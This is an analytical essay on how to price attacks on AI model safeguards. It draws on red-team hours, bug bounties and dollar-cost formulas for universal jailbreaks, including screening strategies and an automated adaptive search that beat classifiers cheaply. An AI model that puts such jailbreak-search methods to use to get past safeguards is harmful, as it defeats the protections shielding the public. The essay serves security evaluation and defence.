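# The falling cost of automated attacks on AI safeguards, and whether a work-factor margin can last

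## Work factor and model safeguards

In computer security, the work factor of a protection mechanism is the money, time or skilled effort needed to defeat it. A mechanism that someone can defeat may still protect if defeating it takes more than the attacker can spend. AI companies now rely on this idea for their models' safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as writing malicious software or designing a dangerous virus. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspects that no company can currently build a model that resists every attack. Its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the company instead tries to make the most useful attacks very expensive to produce, and monitors use of the model so that it can shut down attacks that succeed.

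An expensive attack on a safeguard can become cheap even if the safeguard doesn't change. Much of the expense is skilled labour, and AI systems can now do part of that labour for anyone who pays for the computing time.

### The principle and its first example

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gives engineers eight principles for designing computers that many people share, then adds two from analysts of physical security. Under one of these two, work factor, the designer should compare the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker.

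Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password. There are 26 choices for each letter, so there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords. They give no typing speed, but an attacker typing one guess at a terminal every ten seconds would need about 53 days of nonstop work to try them all, and on average would find the right one halfway through. That is enough protection for many purposes, but a large computer that tries a million passwords a second gets through the same list in 0.46 seconds.

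The password length and the number of guesses are the same in both cases, but the machine makes each guess ten million times faster. The defender can respond by lengthening the password, because each extra letter multiplies the attacker's work by 26. Nine letters would hold off the fast machine for about as long as four held off the typist. Cryptography uses longer keys for the same reason.

### When defeat means finding an error

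Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the work-factor principle applied "only imperfectly" to computers. Passwords are unusually easy to assess because anyone can count the guesses, but many other mechanisms offer nothing to guess. If a program opens a file only to people on a list, a stranger can't get in by trying repeatedly. The stranger has to wait for the hardware to fail or search for a mistake in the program, and Saltzer and Schroeder held that it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long either will take. The program may contain no mistakes, or it may contain one that a good programmer would find in an afternoon.

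This was the usual way to break into a computer at the time. Penetration exercises on many different systems had all ended with users writing programs that reached information they had no right to see. In *Security Design Principles*, Smith recalls that the "tiger teams" of the early 1970s searched systematically for flaws and found them. Smith says people had doubts in 1975 because nobody had seen enough of these searches to estimate how much work the next one would take.

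In a reassessment of the 1975 principles, Smith (2012) found that most analysts and developers had come to accept work factor. It was the reason for requiring complex passwords and large encryption keys, and the profession had learned enough about other kinds of flaw to apply it to them as well. His one remaining reservation was that calculations for different kinds of flaw are often impossible to compare. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both searches by trial and error, but there is no common measure of the effort they take.

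According to Smith, a record of past searches made work factor usable for software flaws. The record for AI model safeguards is only a few years old, and the models and their safeguards change several times a year.

### The safeguards on a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can place checks at every point from the user's text to the model's response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, lists the layers in order: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

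The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. In OpenAI's own tests, which consist of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is an average over tests that the company selected, and it is a poor guide to the cost of an attack, because an attacker can drop the approaches that fail and keep the ones that work.

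Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the main model, that check its inputs and outputs. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers in Fable's place and the user receives a notice. Because the classifier is separate, an attacker who gets around the main model's refusals still has to get past the classifier.

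Every classifier makes mistakes, and its developer chooses whether it more often blocks harmless requests or allows harmful ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately set the boundary so that its classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. An attack that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only this mild material. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin", which differs from the work-factor margin, the gap between the resources an attack requires and those the attacker has.

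Action against accounts works more slowly and over many requests, and it can make an attacker's next attempt harder after one fails. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that no single request would reveal. OpenAI holds accounts it considers higher risk to a stricter standard. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged.

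Defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, is an old idea in security. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter, gives two conditions for it to work. The attacker must need to defeat more than one mechanism, and an attack on one should be unlikely to work on the others. A cash machine that requires both a card and a PIN roughly meets these conditions. If refusal training lets through one attack in ten and a classifier one in a hundred, and the two fail independently, then one attack in a thousand passes both. If the same trick gets past both, the second layer adds almost no protection. Schneider considers independence the hardest condition to achieve, and it may be harder still for AI systems, since a classifier can be a language model with some of the same weaknesses as the model it protects.

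All of this applies only when the developer runs the model. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can run it without the outer layers of safeguards.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards are meant to block, but people disagree about what counts as one. After the launch of Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported that a hacker had published material as proof of a jailbreak and that Anthropic had rejected the claim. The company said a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities.

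Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. Minor jailbreaks unlock only ambiguous material or the buffer of mostly harmless requests. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unlock only some specific dangerous behaviour. Universal jailbreaks unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours with one method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

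The grading had practical consequences in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls when it learned of this, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until the controls were lifted on 30 June. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and classed the jailbreak as minor. That grading is Anthropic's own, and the government did not detail its concern in its letter.

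Universal jailbreaks matter most for two reasons. First, serious harm usually takes many steps, and a jailbreak that works on only one leaves the attacker stuck at the next. Second, a universal jailbreak spreads its development cost over many answers. Schneider pointed out that designing an attack can cost far more than launching it, and that its inventor can then package it for almost anyone to use. A jailbreak that costs $10,000 to develop works out at $10,000 per answer if it yields one answer, but $20 per answer if it yields 500.

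Under its stated policy, Anthropic therefore accepts that narrow jailbreaks will turn up, and tries to make universal ones so slow and costly to develop that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. At the end of June 2026, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but thought it likely that someone would eventually find one.

### A search of unknown size

Model safeguards resemble both cases that Saltzer and Schroeder described. As with a password, an attacker can send an attempt, look at the response and systematically try again, and a program can do this as well as a person. FAR.AI built a toolkit that composed attacks automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. OpenAI uses its own automated attackers before a release, and retests each new model against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

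There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, so an attacker who has tried half of them has done half the work and knows that the right one is among the rest. Language models have no comparable total, because their possible inputs are practically endless and nobody knows what share of them would work. A thousand failures rule out a thousand inputs. They may also teach the attacker something, since a model's response carries more information than a rejected password does. An attacker who learns from each response can shorten the search, but how much shorter it becomes is just as hard to predict.

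A test can therefore set an upper limit on a safeguard's work factor, but not a lower one. If a tester breaks a safeguard for $1,000, its work factor is at most $1,000, at least for somebody with the same skills and tools. If a tester spends $1,000 and fails, there may still be a cheaper route that the tester did not think of. FAR.AI gives this caution about its own prices, which describe an attacker who uses its toolkit, and it does not certify that the models its attacks failed to break are secure. Two searches for flaws in the same model can also produce very different results. Before Fable 5 launched, an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window.

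Schneider points out that a defender wants a system that particular attackers cannot subvert, but can test it only against particular attacks. Nobody knows how to derive all the attacks a given attacker might attempt.

### Margin and the attacker's bill

Work factor becomes a measure of protection only beside a particular attacker's means. The margin is the work factor divided by what that attacker can spend:

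margin = work factor ÷ attacker's resources

When the margin is above 1, the attack requires more resources than the attacker has. Suppose the attacker in the password example has one week. A full search at the terminal takes 53 days, so the margin is about 7.6. With the fast machine, the margin is less than one millionth.

A safeguard's margin depends on the attacker. Schneider's list of threats runs from people who get into a system by accident, through criminals and terrorist groups, to nation-states. A safeguard may take too much work for the first few to break, but not for a nation-state. He does not ask defenders to repair every flaw, because the attackers they face will be unable to exploit some of them. He also warns that a flaw nobody can exploit today may become exploitable later.

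The work factor itself is a sum, and its parts respond differently to automation.

| Part of the bill | Four-letter password | Safeguards on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | Seconds of typing, or a millionth of a second of machine time | The fee for one query |
| Number of attempts | At most 456,976 | Unknown |
| Skilled labour | None | Devising attacks, interpreting responses, judging whether the answers are any good |
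| Reuse | One account, until its owner changes the password | Every request that the jailbreak covers, until the developer blocks it |
| Costs the defender adds | None in the example | Lost accounts, delays, starting again after a repair |

Developing an attack costs *np* + *L* + *D*, where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the price of each attempt, *L* is the cost of skilled labour and *D* is the cost added by the defender. If the attack is used *k* times, each use costs 1/*k* of that sum plus the cost of launching the attack.

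Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks covers many of the same factors. It scores how many tasks a jailbreak works on, which determines how widely it can be reused; how much effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack; and how easily an attacker can obtain the method, since attackers don't have to find a method themselves if it is already public. It also scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which affects how valuable it is and so how much someone would be willing to spend on it.

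Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. At those prices, an attempt that uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 5.6 cents, so 10,000 attempts cost $560. In an illustrative case, the attack also takes 100 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour and $440 in replacement accounts. The total is $11,000, more than nine tenths of it for labour, and the margin against an attacker with $5,000 is 2.2. If a program can do the expert's work for $1,000, then without any change to the safeguard, the total falls to $2,000 and the margin to 0.4.

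## Effort measured in expert hours

In that example, skilled labour accounted for more than 90% of the attacker's costs. The most cited measure of a safeguard's strength is the number of hours a skilled red team needs to find a universal jailbreak, which counts only this labour. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses.

The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by late 2025. Its testers pose as attackers. The quality of the answers they extract matters as well as the time they take, because a jailbreak that makes a model comply can also make it worse at the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that the jailbreaks its testers find yield answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no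 safeguards.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the two attacks worked about equally well. AISI links such progress to layers of protection that several companies had added, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

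AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, so the hours they spent measure how long each safeguard delayed them.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on which company made it and what the attacker asks for. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of AISI's red team, Davies says that among the latest models from different companies, some took the team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. On the same model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours and one for other harmful requests about 10 minutes. Companies build some of their classifiers for a single subject, so requests on other subjects meet weaker protection. This helps to explain why a model can look very robust in its developer's tests while people post harmful outputs from it on the day it comes out. AISI saw even less progress on open-weight models.

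More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but nowhere near 40 times better, in a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. AISI plotted how often the attacks succeeded on each model against the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The relation was weak (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.3), so a straight line based on the science scores accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. A more capable model might be better at recognising what a user is really after, and Davies recalls that people in the field once thought such models would be harder to fool.

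The competition measured success rates, not hours, and GPQA is a narrow proxy for general ability. Still, the result fits what AISI's testers saw in their own work. They think robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the company doesn't also improve the weaker model that monitors it.

### Thousands of hours from outsiders

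Anthropic measured effort by inviting large numbers of outsiders to attack one system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such tests of the classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The first test was a two-month bug bounty on a prototype. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any technique they liked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to produce detailed answers to all ten. It counted 183 people as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, about 16 hours each, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

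Anthropic revised the system and opened a public demo from 3 to 10 February 2025, challenging participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and used more than 300,000 chats. In total, nearly 14,000 people tried the demo and spent more than 10,000 hours on it.

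The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found.

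If every hour of effort had the same small chance *r* of producing a universal jailbreak, the bounty's 3,000 hours without success would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate higher than one per 1,000 hours. This is because the probability of no success in 3,000 hours is about e^(−3000*r*), which falls below 5 per cent once *r* exceeds one in 1,000. The demo's rate of one in 3,700 hours is below that limit, so the bounty result does not rule it out.

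But the hours were not equally productive. The successes in the demo all came at the end, which suggests that people were learning as they went, and a few gifted attackers may find more in a day than the rest find in a month. The calculation therefore applies only to groups of attackers similar to the one Anthropic recruited.

Anthropic's 3,700 hours and AISI's seven hours measure different things, so their ratio does not show that Anthropic's system was 500 times stronger. AISI counted the time its own experts spent on a search that succeeded. Anthropic added up the time of everyone who searched, including the hundreds who failed, and the person who found the universal jailbreak may have accounted for only a small part of the total.

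### Figures from 2026

AISI's later results mostly concern help with cyberattacks. OpenAI reported in its April 2026 system card (test report) for GPT-5.5 that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert red-teaming. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. A New York Times article from May, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), also reported a figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot.

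AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds on GPT-5.6, which followed in the summer. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and that these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each one it learned of. AISI expected further testing to find more of the same kind.

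The September results for GPT-6 Astra were better for the defender. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden help while preserving the model's ability to do the task. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them. It reported the effort behind those searches in hours of computing, so it can't be compared directly with the six expert hours for GPT-5.5.

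### Why the 40-fold figure is not a trend

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the December 2025 result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Two systems are too few to establish the rate of progress this wording suggests. If the time had kept multiplying by 40 every six months, the next system would have taken 280 hours to break and the one after that 11,200, more than five years of full-time work, but GPT-5.5 took six hours. That test concerned cyberattacks, not biology, so it doesn't show that biological safeguards stopped improving, but it does show that one can predict little about a new system from the 40-fold comparison.

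AISI itself makes a narrower claim in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, saying that the increase applies to "certain models and categories of harmful requests" and that the progress is not universal.

The two times also measure different activities. In the first test, the expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack, whereas in the second, the expert had to invent one. If the first company had blocked that one known attack before the test, breaking the same system might have taken hours, and the ratio would have been smaller.

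Chance also matters, because each recorded time comes from a single search and searches vary in length. If we again assume that the chance of success is the same at every moment, the times for two equally strong safeguards would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one pair of tests out of 20. AISI's two systems therefore probably do differ in strength, especially as Davies reports similar gaps elsewhere, but the true difference could easily be 10-fold or 100-fold.

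### What goes into an hour

The number of hours depends on the searchers as much as on the safeguard. Let *W* be the amount of searching that a safeguard demands and *s* the amount that a team gets through in an hour. The time to a jailbreak is then

hours = *W* ÷ *s*

Published figures give only the hours. If a company doubles *W* while the red team doubles *s*, the hours stay the same, and a reader may conclude that nothing has changed. This may have happened with the results from 2025 and 2026. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders made progress, his team also came up with more sophisticated attacks. OpenAI likewise notes that its outside testers build up knowledge from one launch to the next. Six hours in 2026 may therefore represent a stronger safeguard than seven hours did in 2025. To find out, AISI would have to attack an old system again with its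 current tools.

Access raises *s* too. While testing GPT-5.6, AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI had also given AISI versions of its models without some of their protections, and had switched off certain defences so that the testers could examine the others separately. Such access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it doesn't say how much longer, and the margin against a novice depends on that figure.

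Expert hours also leave out the work done by software. The Star describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own software to send it thousands of automated questions, and eventually it answered. Measuring that session in expert hours would count the four experts' time, but not the thousands of queries or the computing behind them. In the attacker's bill, expert hours capture *L*, the skilled labour, and omit *np*, the cost of the attempts. The omission is small as long as people do most of the work. As software takes over, *L* can fall towards zero while the total cost falls much less, and a safeguard will look weaker in expert hours than it is in money.

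A figure in expert hours can also make an attack look harder than it is. An attacker without experts may see a figure of seven expert hours and give up, or a defender may assume they will, even though a program could do the same work for anyone who has it. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the generation of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Somebody still has to write such a program, but that work doesn't have to be repeated for each new target the way manual work does.

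OpenAI already reports its own searches in GPU-hours, the running time of the chips that AI models use. For GPT-5.6 it spent more than 700,000, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, or about a month of running 1,000 of them. For Astra it reports 200,000, which covers running the model under attack but not the models attacking it. OpenAI also says its methods had become more efficient in the meantime, so the lower figure doesn't mean the search was smaller.

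GPU-hours also don't convert into expert hours at any fixed rate. Using the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, GPT-5.6 completed 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks before the company strengthened the safeguards and none afterwards, compared with about 83 per cent with no safeguards. AISI's experts, with their own software and inside access, found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on the same model, often within hours. The automated search's 700,000 GPU-hours had not replaced a few hours of expert work, either because the experts knew where to look or because the search was looking for the wrong things.

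### What hours can still rank

The measure is more useful for comparing safeguards tested by the same team. If the same people attack two safeguards in the same month with the same tools, *s* is roughly equal in both tests, so the ratio of the hours is close to the ratio of the work. The two ratios may differ somewhat because a team's tools may suit one defence better than another, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 10 minutes and five hours.

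For this reason, Davies's comparison within a single model is better evidence than the 40-fold figure. It holds the company and the model's general ability constant. The main difference is that the company had invested specifically in protection against biological misuse, and the team needed about 30 times as long to break that protection. Some of that gap may come from the subject itself. AISI points out that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the company can block more of it without hindering ordinary users. But companies had the same advantage when the team was breaking biological safeguards in 10 minutes, so the subject alone can't explain why it later took hours.

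Seven hours is less than a day's work for an expert, and against a team like AISI's the margin is below 1 for every system it has tested. Safeguard engineering matters more against people who can't invent an attack and rely on published ones. The first of AISI's two systems was broken by an attack that anyone could have found, while breaking the second required someone able to devise a new one.

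## Effort measured in dollars

Measuring effort in dollars combines a person's wages with a program's computing time, which becomes more useful as programs take over the work. So far, though, the published prices cover little except the cost of the attempts, which a count of expert hours leaves out.

### Average spend divided by success rate

The simplest price is the attacker's average spending on a request, divided by the share of requests on which the attack works:

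cost per success = average spend per request ÷ attack success rate

Suppose an attacker tries to get answers to 100 harmful requests, spends $2 on each and gets 20 answers. The cost per success is $2 ÷ 0.2 = $10, which includes the money spent on the 80 failures.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to evaluate a defence. The team trained a small open-weight model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before it answers. Seven automated attacks succeeded on an average of 75 per cent of requests against the original model and 14.5 per cent against the trained one. The team measures the attacker's effort in conversation turns, attempts or rounds of search, depending on the attack, so converting it to dollars requires a price for each unit. Password researchers similarly measure strength by the expected number of guesses before one succeeds.

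The training multiplied the cost per success by between 3.1 and 122, depending on the attack. For the attack with the largest increase, the success rate fell from 86.7 to 1.7 per cent, a factor of 51, and the attacker made about 2.4 times as many attempts per request. The 122 figure is fragile because it rests on only two successes in 120 requests. A third success would have reduced the multiplier to about 81, and one fewer would have doubled it. With no successes, the formula divides by zero, so testers need another way to price an attack on the best-defended models.

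The formula also works with published success rates per attempt. For jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt succeeds at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. That is an average of one success in 71 attempts for Astra and one in 18 for Gemini. Assuming for illustration that each attempt costs 20 cents, a success costs about $14 on Astra and $3.50 on Gemini.

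These prices are for one success with whatever mix of attacks the tester chose. An attacker can't learn from them which attack will work on the next request, or whether any one attack works on most requests.

### The price of a reusable attack

A universal jailbreak costs more to find than a single answer, partly because the attacker has to check that it works reliably. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of July 2026, include this checking in their estimate. They imagine an attacker who has a large pool of candidate attacks and works through it in random order until one proves universal. The expected cost is

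price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

The price per attempt is the model's fee for the text that goes in and comes out, averaged over the pool.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. A careful attacker first screens each candidate on 8 harmful requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Survivors are tested on 103 requests, including the first 8. The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation, and gives an 80 per cent chance of recognising a candidate with a true success rate of 85 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking one with a true rate of exactly 75 per cent for something better. If a share *s* of candidates passes the screen, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95*s* attempts per candidate.

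The number of candidates tried is 1 divided by the share that passes both tests. The last factor, redundancy, raises the price when the successful candidates are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues calculate it by comparing the techniques in each pair of successes. If there are two equally good successes, and half of all the techniques they use are common to both, the factor is 1.5.

Suppose that each attempt costs $0.02, 5 per cent of candidates pass the screen, 2 per cent work and the redundancy factor is 1.5. The attacker then needs

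8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate

1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 candidates

$0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.5 = $19.13

Most of the saving comes from the screen. A candidate that fails it costs 16 cents, while a full test costs $2.06. An attacker who gave every candidate the full test would pay about $155 for the same result, eight times as much as with the screen.

The redundancy factor is harder to justify than the others. If 20 candidates in a pool of 1,000 work, an attacker who tries them in random order will need about 48 tries on average to find one that works, whether or not the 20 resemble one another. Without the factor, the attack in the example costs $12.75. Similarity matters more after the first success, since the company may disable many near-duplicates with one repair. It also matters to an attacker with a different pool, which may lack the technique that all the successes share.

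### Four models and 1,500 combinations

FAR.AI began with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All of these attacks are fixed, meaning that their wording, including that of any follow-up message, is written in advance and does not change in response to the target.

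FAR.AI tried the combinations on four models in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). It wrote 72 harmful requests for each domain. Half ask for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, and half state a plainly harmful aim. Testing every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested them in stages. It first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, then tried those that worked on at least half of them on 24 new ones. It tested the combinations that passed that round on all 72, using its 75 per cent threshold for a universal jailbreak.

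Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither the search nor the combinations produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Each of the 63 and 18 jailbreaks is universal in at least one domain, but not necessarily in all five. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew harmful information from every domain, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

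The scoring may partly explain the biology result. An answer counted as a success only if all three automated graders passed it. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly passed only 2.3 per cent of the failures but had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. If the graders missed successes evenly at that rate, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98 per cent of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75 per cent.

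In biology the graders missed a third of the real successes, so a jailbreak that worked on most requests could easily have fallen short of the bar. If the misses had been spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would have scored about 67 per cent and failed, but they can't have been, because the earlier Grok 4.3 yielded ten universal jailbreaks for biology. Timm and colleagues think the errors leave the comparison between models intact, which is plausible, since the graders missed similar shares on Grok 4.3 and Gemini. Because of the errors, though, the dollar figures probably overstate the cost of breaking the two weaker models.

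### Several prices for one model

Timm and colleagues give three prices for each of the weaker models:

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending ÷ jailbreaks found, all domains | $58 | $278 |
| Formula with the screen, by domain | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| Formula without the screen, by domain | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

The ranges leave out biology, where the search found nothing to price.

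The first row applies the cost-per-success formula to jailbreaks instead of answers. Multiplying the cost per jailbreak by the number of jailbreaks implies that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on random search against Grok and $5,000 against Gemini. The formula treats every jailbreak as equally useful, even if many are copies of one idea.

The second row is higher than the first because it includes the redundancy factor and discounts candidates that only just reach the bar. It also gives the cost for each domain separately, whereas a jailbreak counts towards the first row if it works in any domain. The third row is the cost to an attacker who runs the full test of 103 requests on every candidate. This attacker finds the same kind of jailbreak but wastes most of the money on candidates that a few requests would have eliminated. The safeguards are the same, so the higher cost is due to the attacker's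 method.

The choice of formula can change which of a model's safeguards looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 by the simple average, which makes cyber its cheapest domain. Under the formula with the screen, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. This could happen if many of the cyber successes were similar or borderline, because the simple average counts each success in full.

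The ranking of the models is steadier than the prices. Timm and colleagues changed the formula's settings one at a time and compared the median price over the five domains. At every setting, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break and Gemini came next. Grok's median was $925 with no screen, $122 with a screen of 3 requests, $164 with the standard 8 and $323 with 30. The price rises again with longer screens because the screening itself becomes a large expense. Gemini's median followed the same pattern, falling from $3,300 to $285 and then rising to $979.

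The size of the full test has a larger effect on the price. In these trials, the test ranged from 21 to 441 requests, depending on how finely the attacker wanted to separate good candidates from borderline ones, and the price rose roughly in proportion. An attacker who accepts rough evidence pays much less than one who wants near certainty, and nobody knows which kind is more common.

In the sensitivity tests, raising the bar for a universal jailbreak from 75 per cent of requests to 90 lowers the estimated price, because a better jailbreak takes less money to confirm. Success rates close to 100 per cent vary less from sample to sample, so the sample-size calculation requires far fewer requests: 142 at a bar of 60 per cent, 103 at 75 and 25 at 90. Fewer candidates pass the higher bar, which makes the search more expensive, but the saving on tests is larger.

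### The $14,200 floor

Like the simple formula, this one divides by zero when no candidate worked. In that case, Timm and colleagues use the highest success rate that is still plausible given the failures. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 hours of Anthropic's bug bounty, 1,000 failures rule out any rate above 3 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker needs 333 candidates on average, and more if the rate is lower. The price of such a search appears in the results as ">$14.2k".

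This entry appears in all ten places for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the biology places for the other two models. It is also the same with and without the screen. That is strange, because two terms in the formula should vary. The price per attempt differs between models, and the screen should cut the number of attempts per candidate from 103 to little more than 8 on a model that resists nearly everything.

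The shared figure therefore seems to be based on one price for all models and a full test of nearly every candidate. The sensitivity tests also suggest this. When Timm and colleagues varied the screen's length and strictness, the floor never fell below $12,500, although Grok's price changed more than sevenfold.

The single price is also too high for at least one model. Dividing $14,200 across 333 candidates with 103 attempts each gives about 41 cents per attempt, or 28 cents if the calculation included the red-teamer's 500 combinations. The random search against Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700 for at least 40,000 attempts, or at most about 9 cents each. At that price, Grok's floor for biology would be a few thousand dollars even without a screen.

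For an attacker who does screen, and for whom almost nothing passes, the floor would be 8/103 of the published figure, or about $1,100 at the same price per attempt. That is still more than the screening attacker pays in any of the domains where Gemini failed, so the ranking would not change, but the margin may not hold. Against the attacker with $5,000 in the earlier example, a floor of $14,200 guarantees a margin of at least 2.8, while a floor of $1,100 guarantees only 0.22, which is too low to price that attacker out.

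FAR.AI's headline figure of "more than a hundredfold" comes from comparing the simple average of $58 with this floor. A fairer comparison uses the prices without the screen, where the attacker runs the full test on every candidate and every model. By that comparison, the floor is 15 to 20 times Grok's price and about 2 to 7 times Gemini's. The true gap may be much larger, because a search that finds nothing sets no upper limit on the cost.

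Even a correct floor would apply only to the average cost of finding a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues write that, if a jailbreak exists, they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it, but a lucky attacker could spend less. If 3 in 1,000 candidates work, there is about a one-in-ten chance of finding one among the first 33, at a tenth of the average cost.

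More importantly, the floor applies only to fixed attacks that combine these 67 techniques, not to attacks built from others. It reflects how common working combinations could be, given that 1,000 random ones failed. It isn't a market price for a jailbreak. FAR.AI presents the ranking as a minimum standard.

### Costs outside the price

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on the target's responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but excluded them because repeating an adaptive search for every combination and request would have been too expensive. A single search can still be cheap to run. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated adaptive search had beaten two leading classifier systems for about $330 and $210 in queries. The search had taken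 months to develop and ran from accounts exempt from bans. Both companies later added mitigations.

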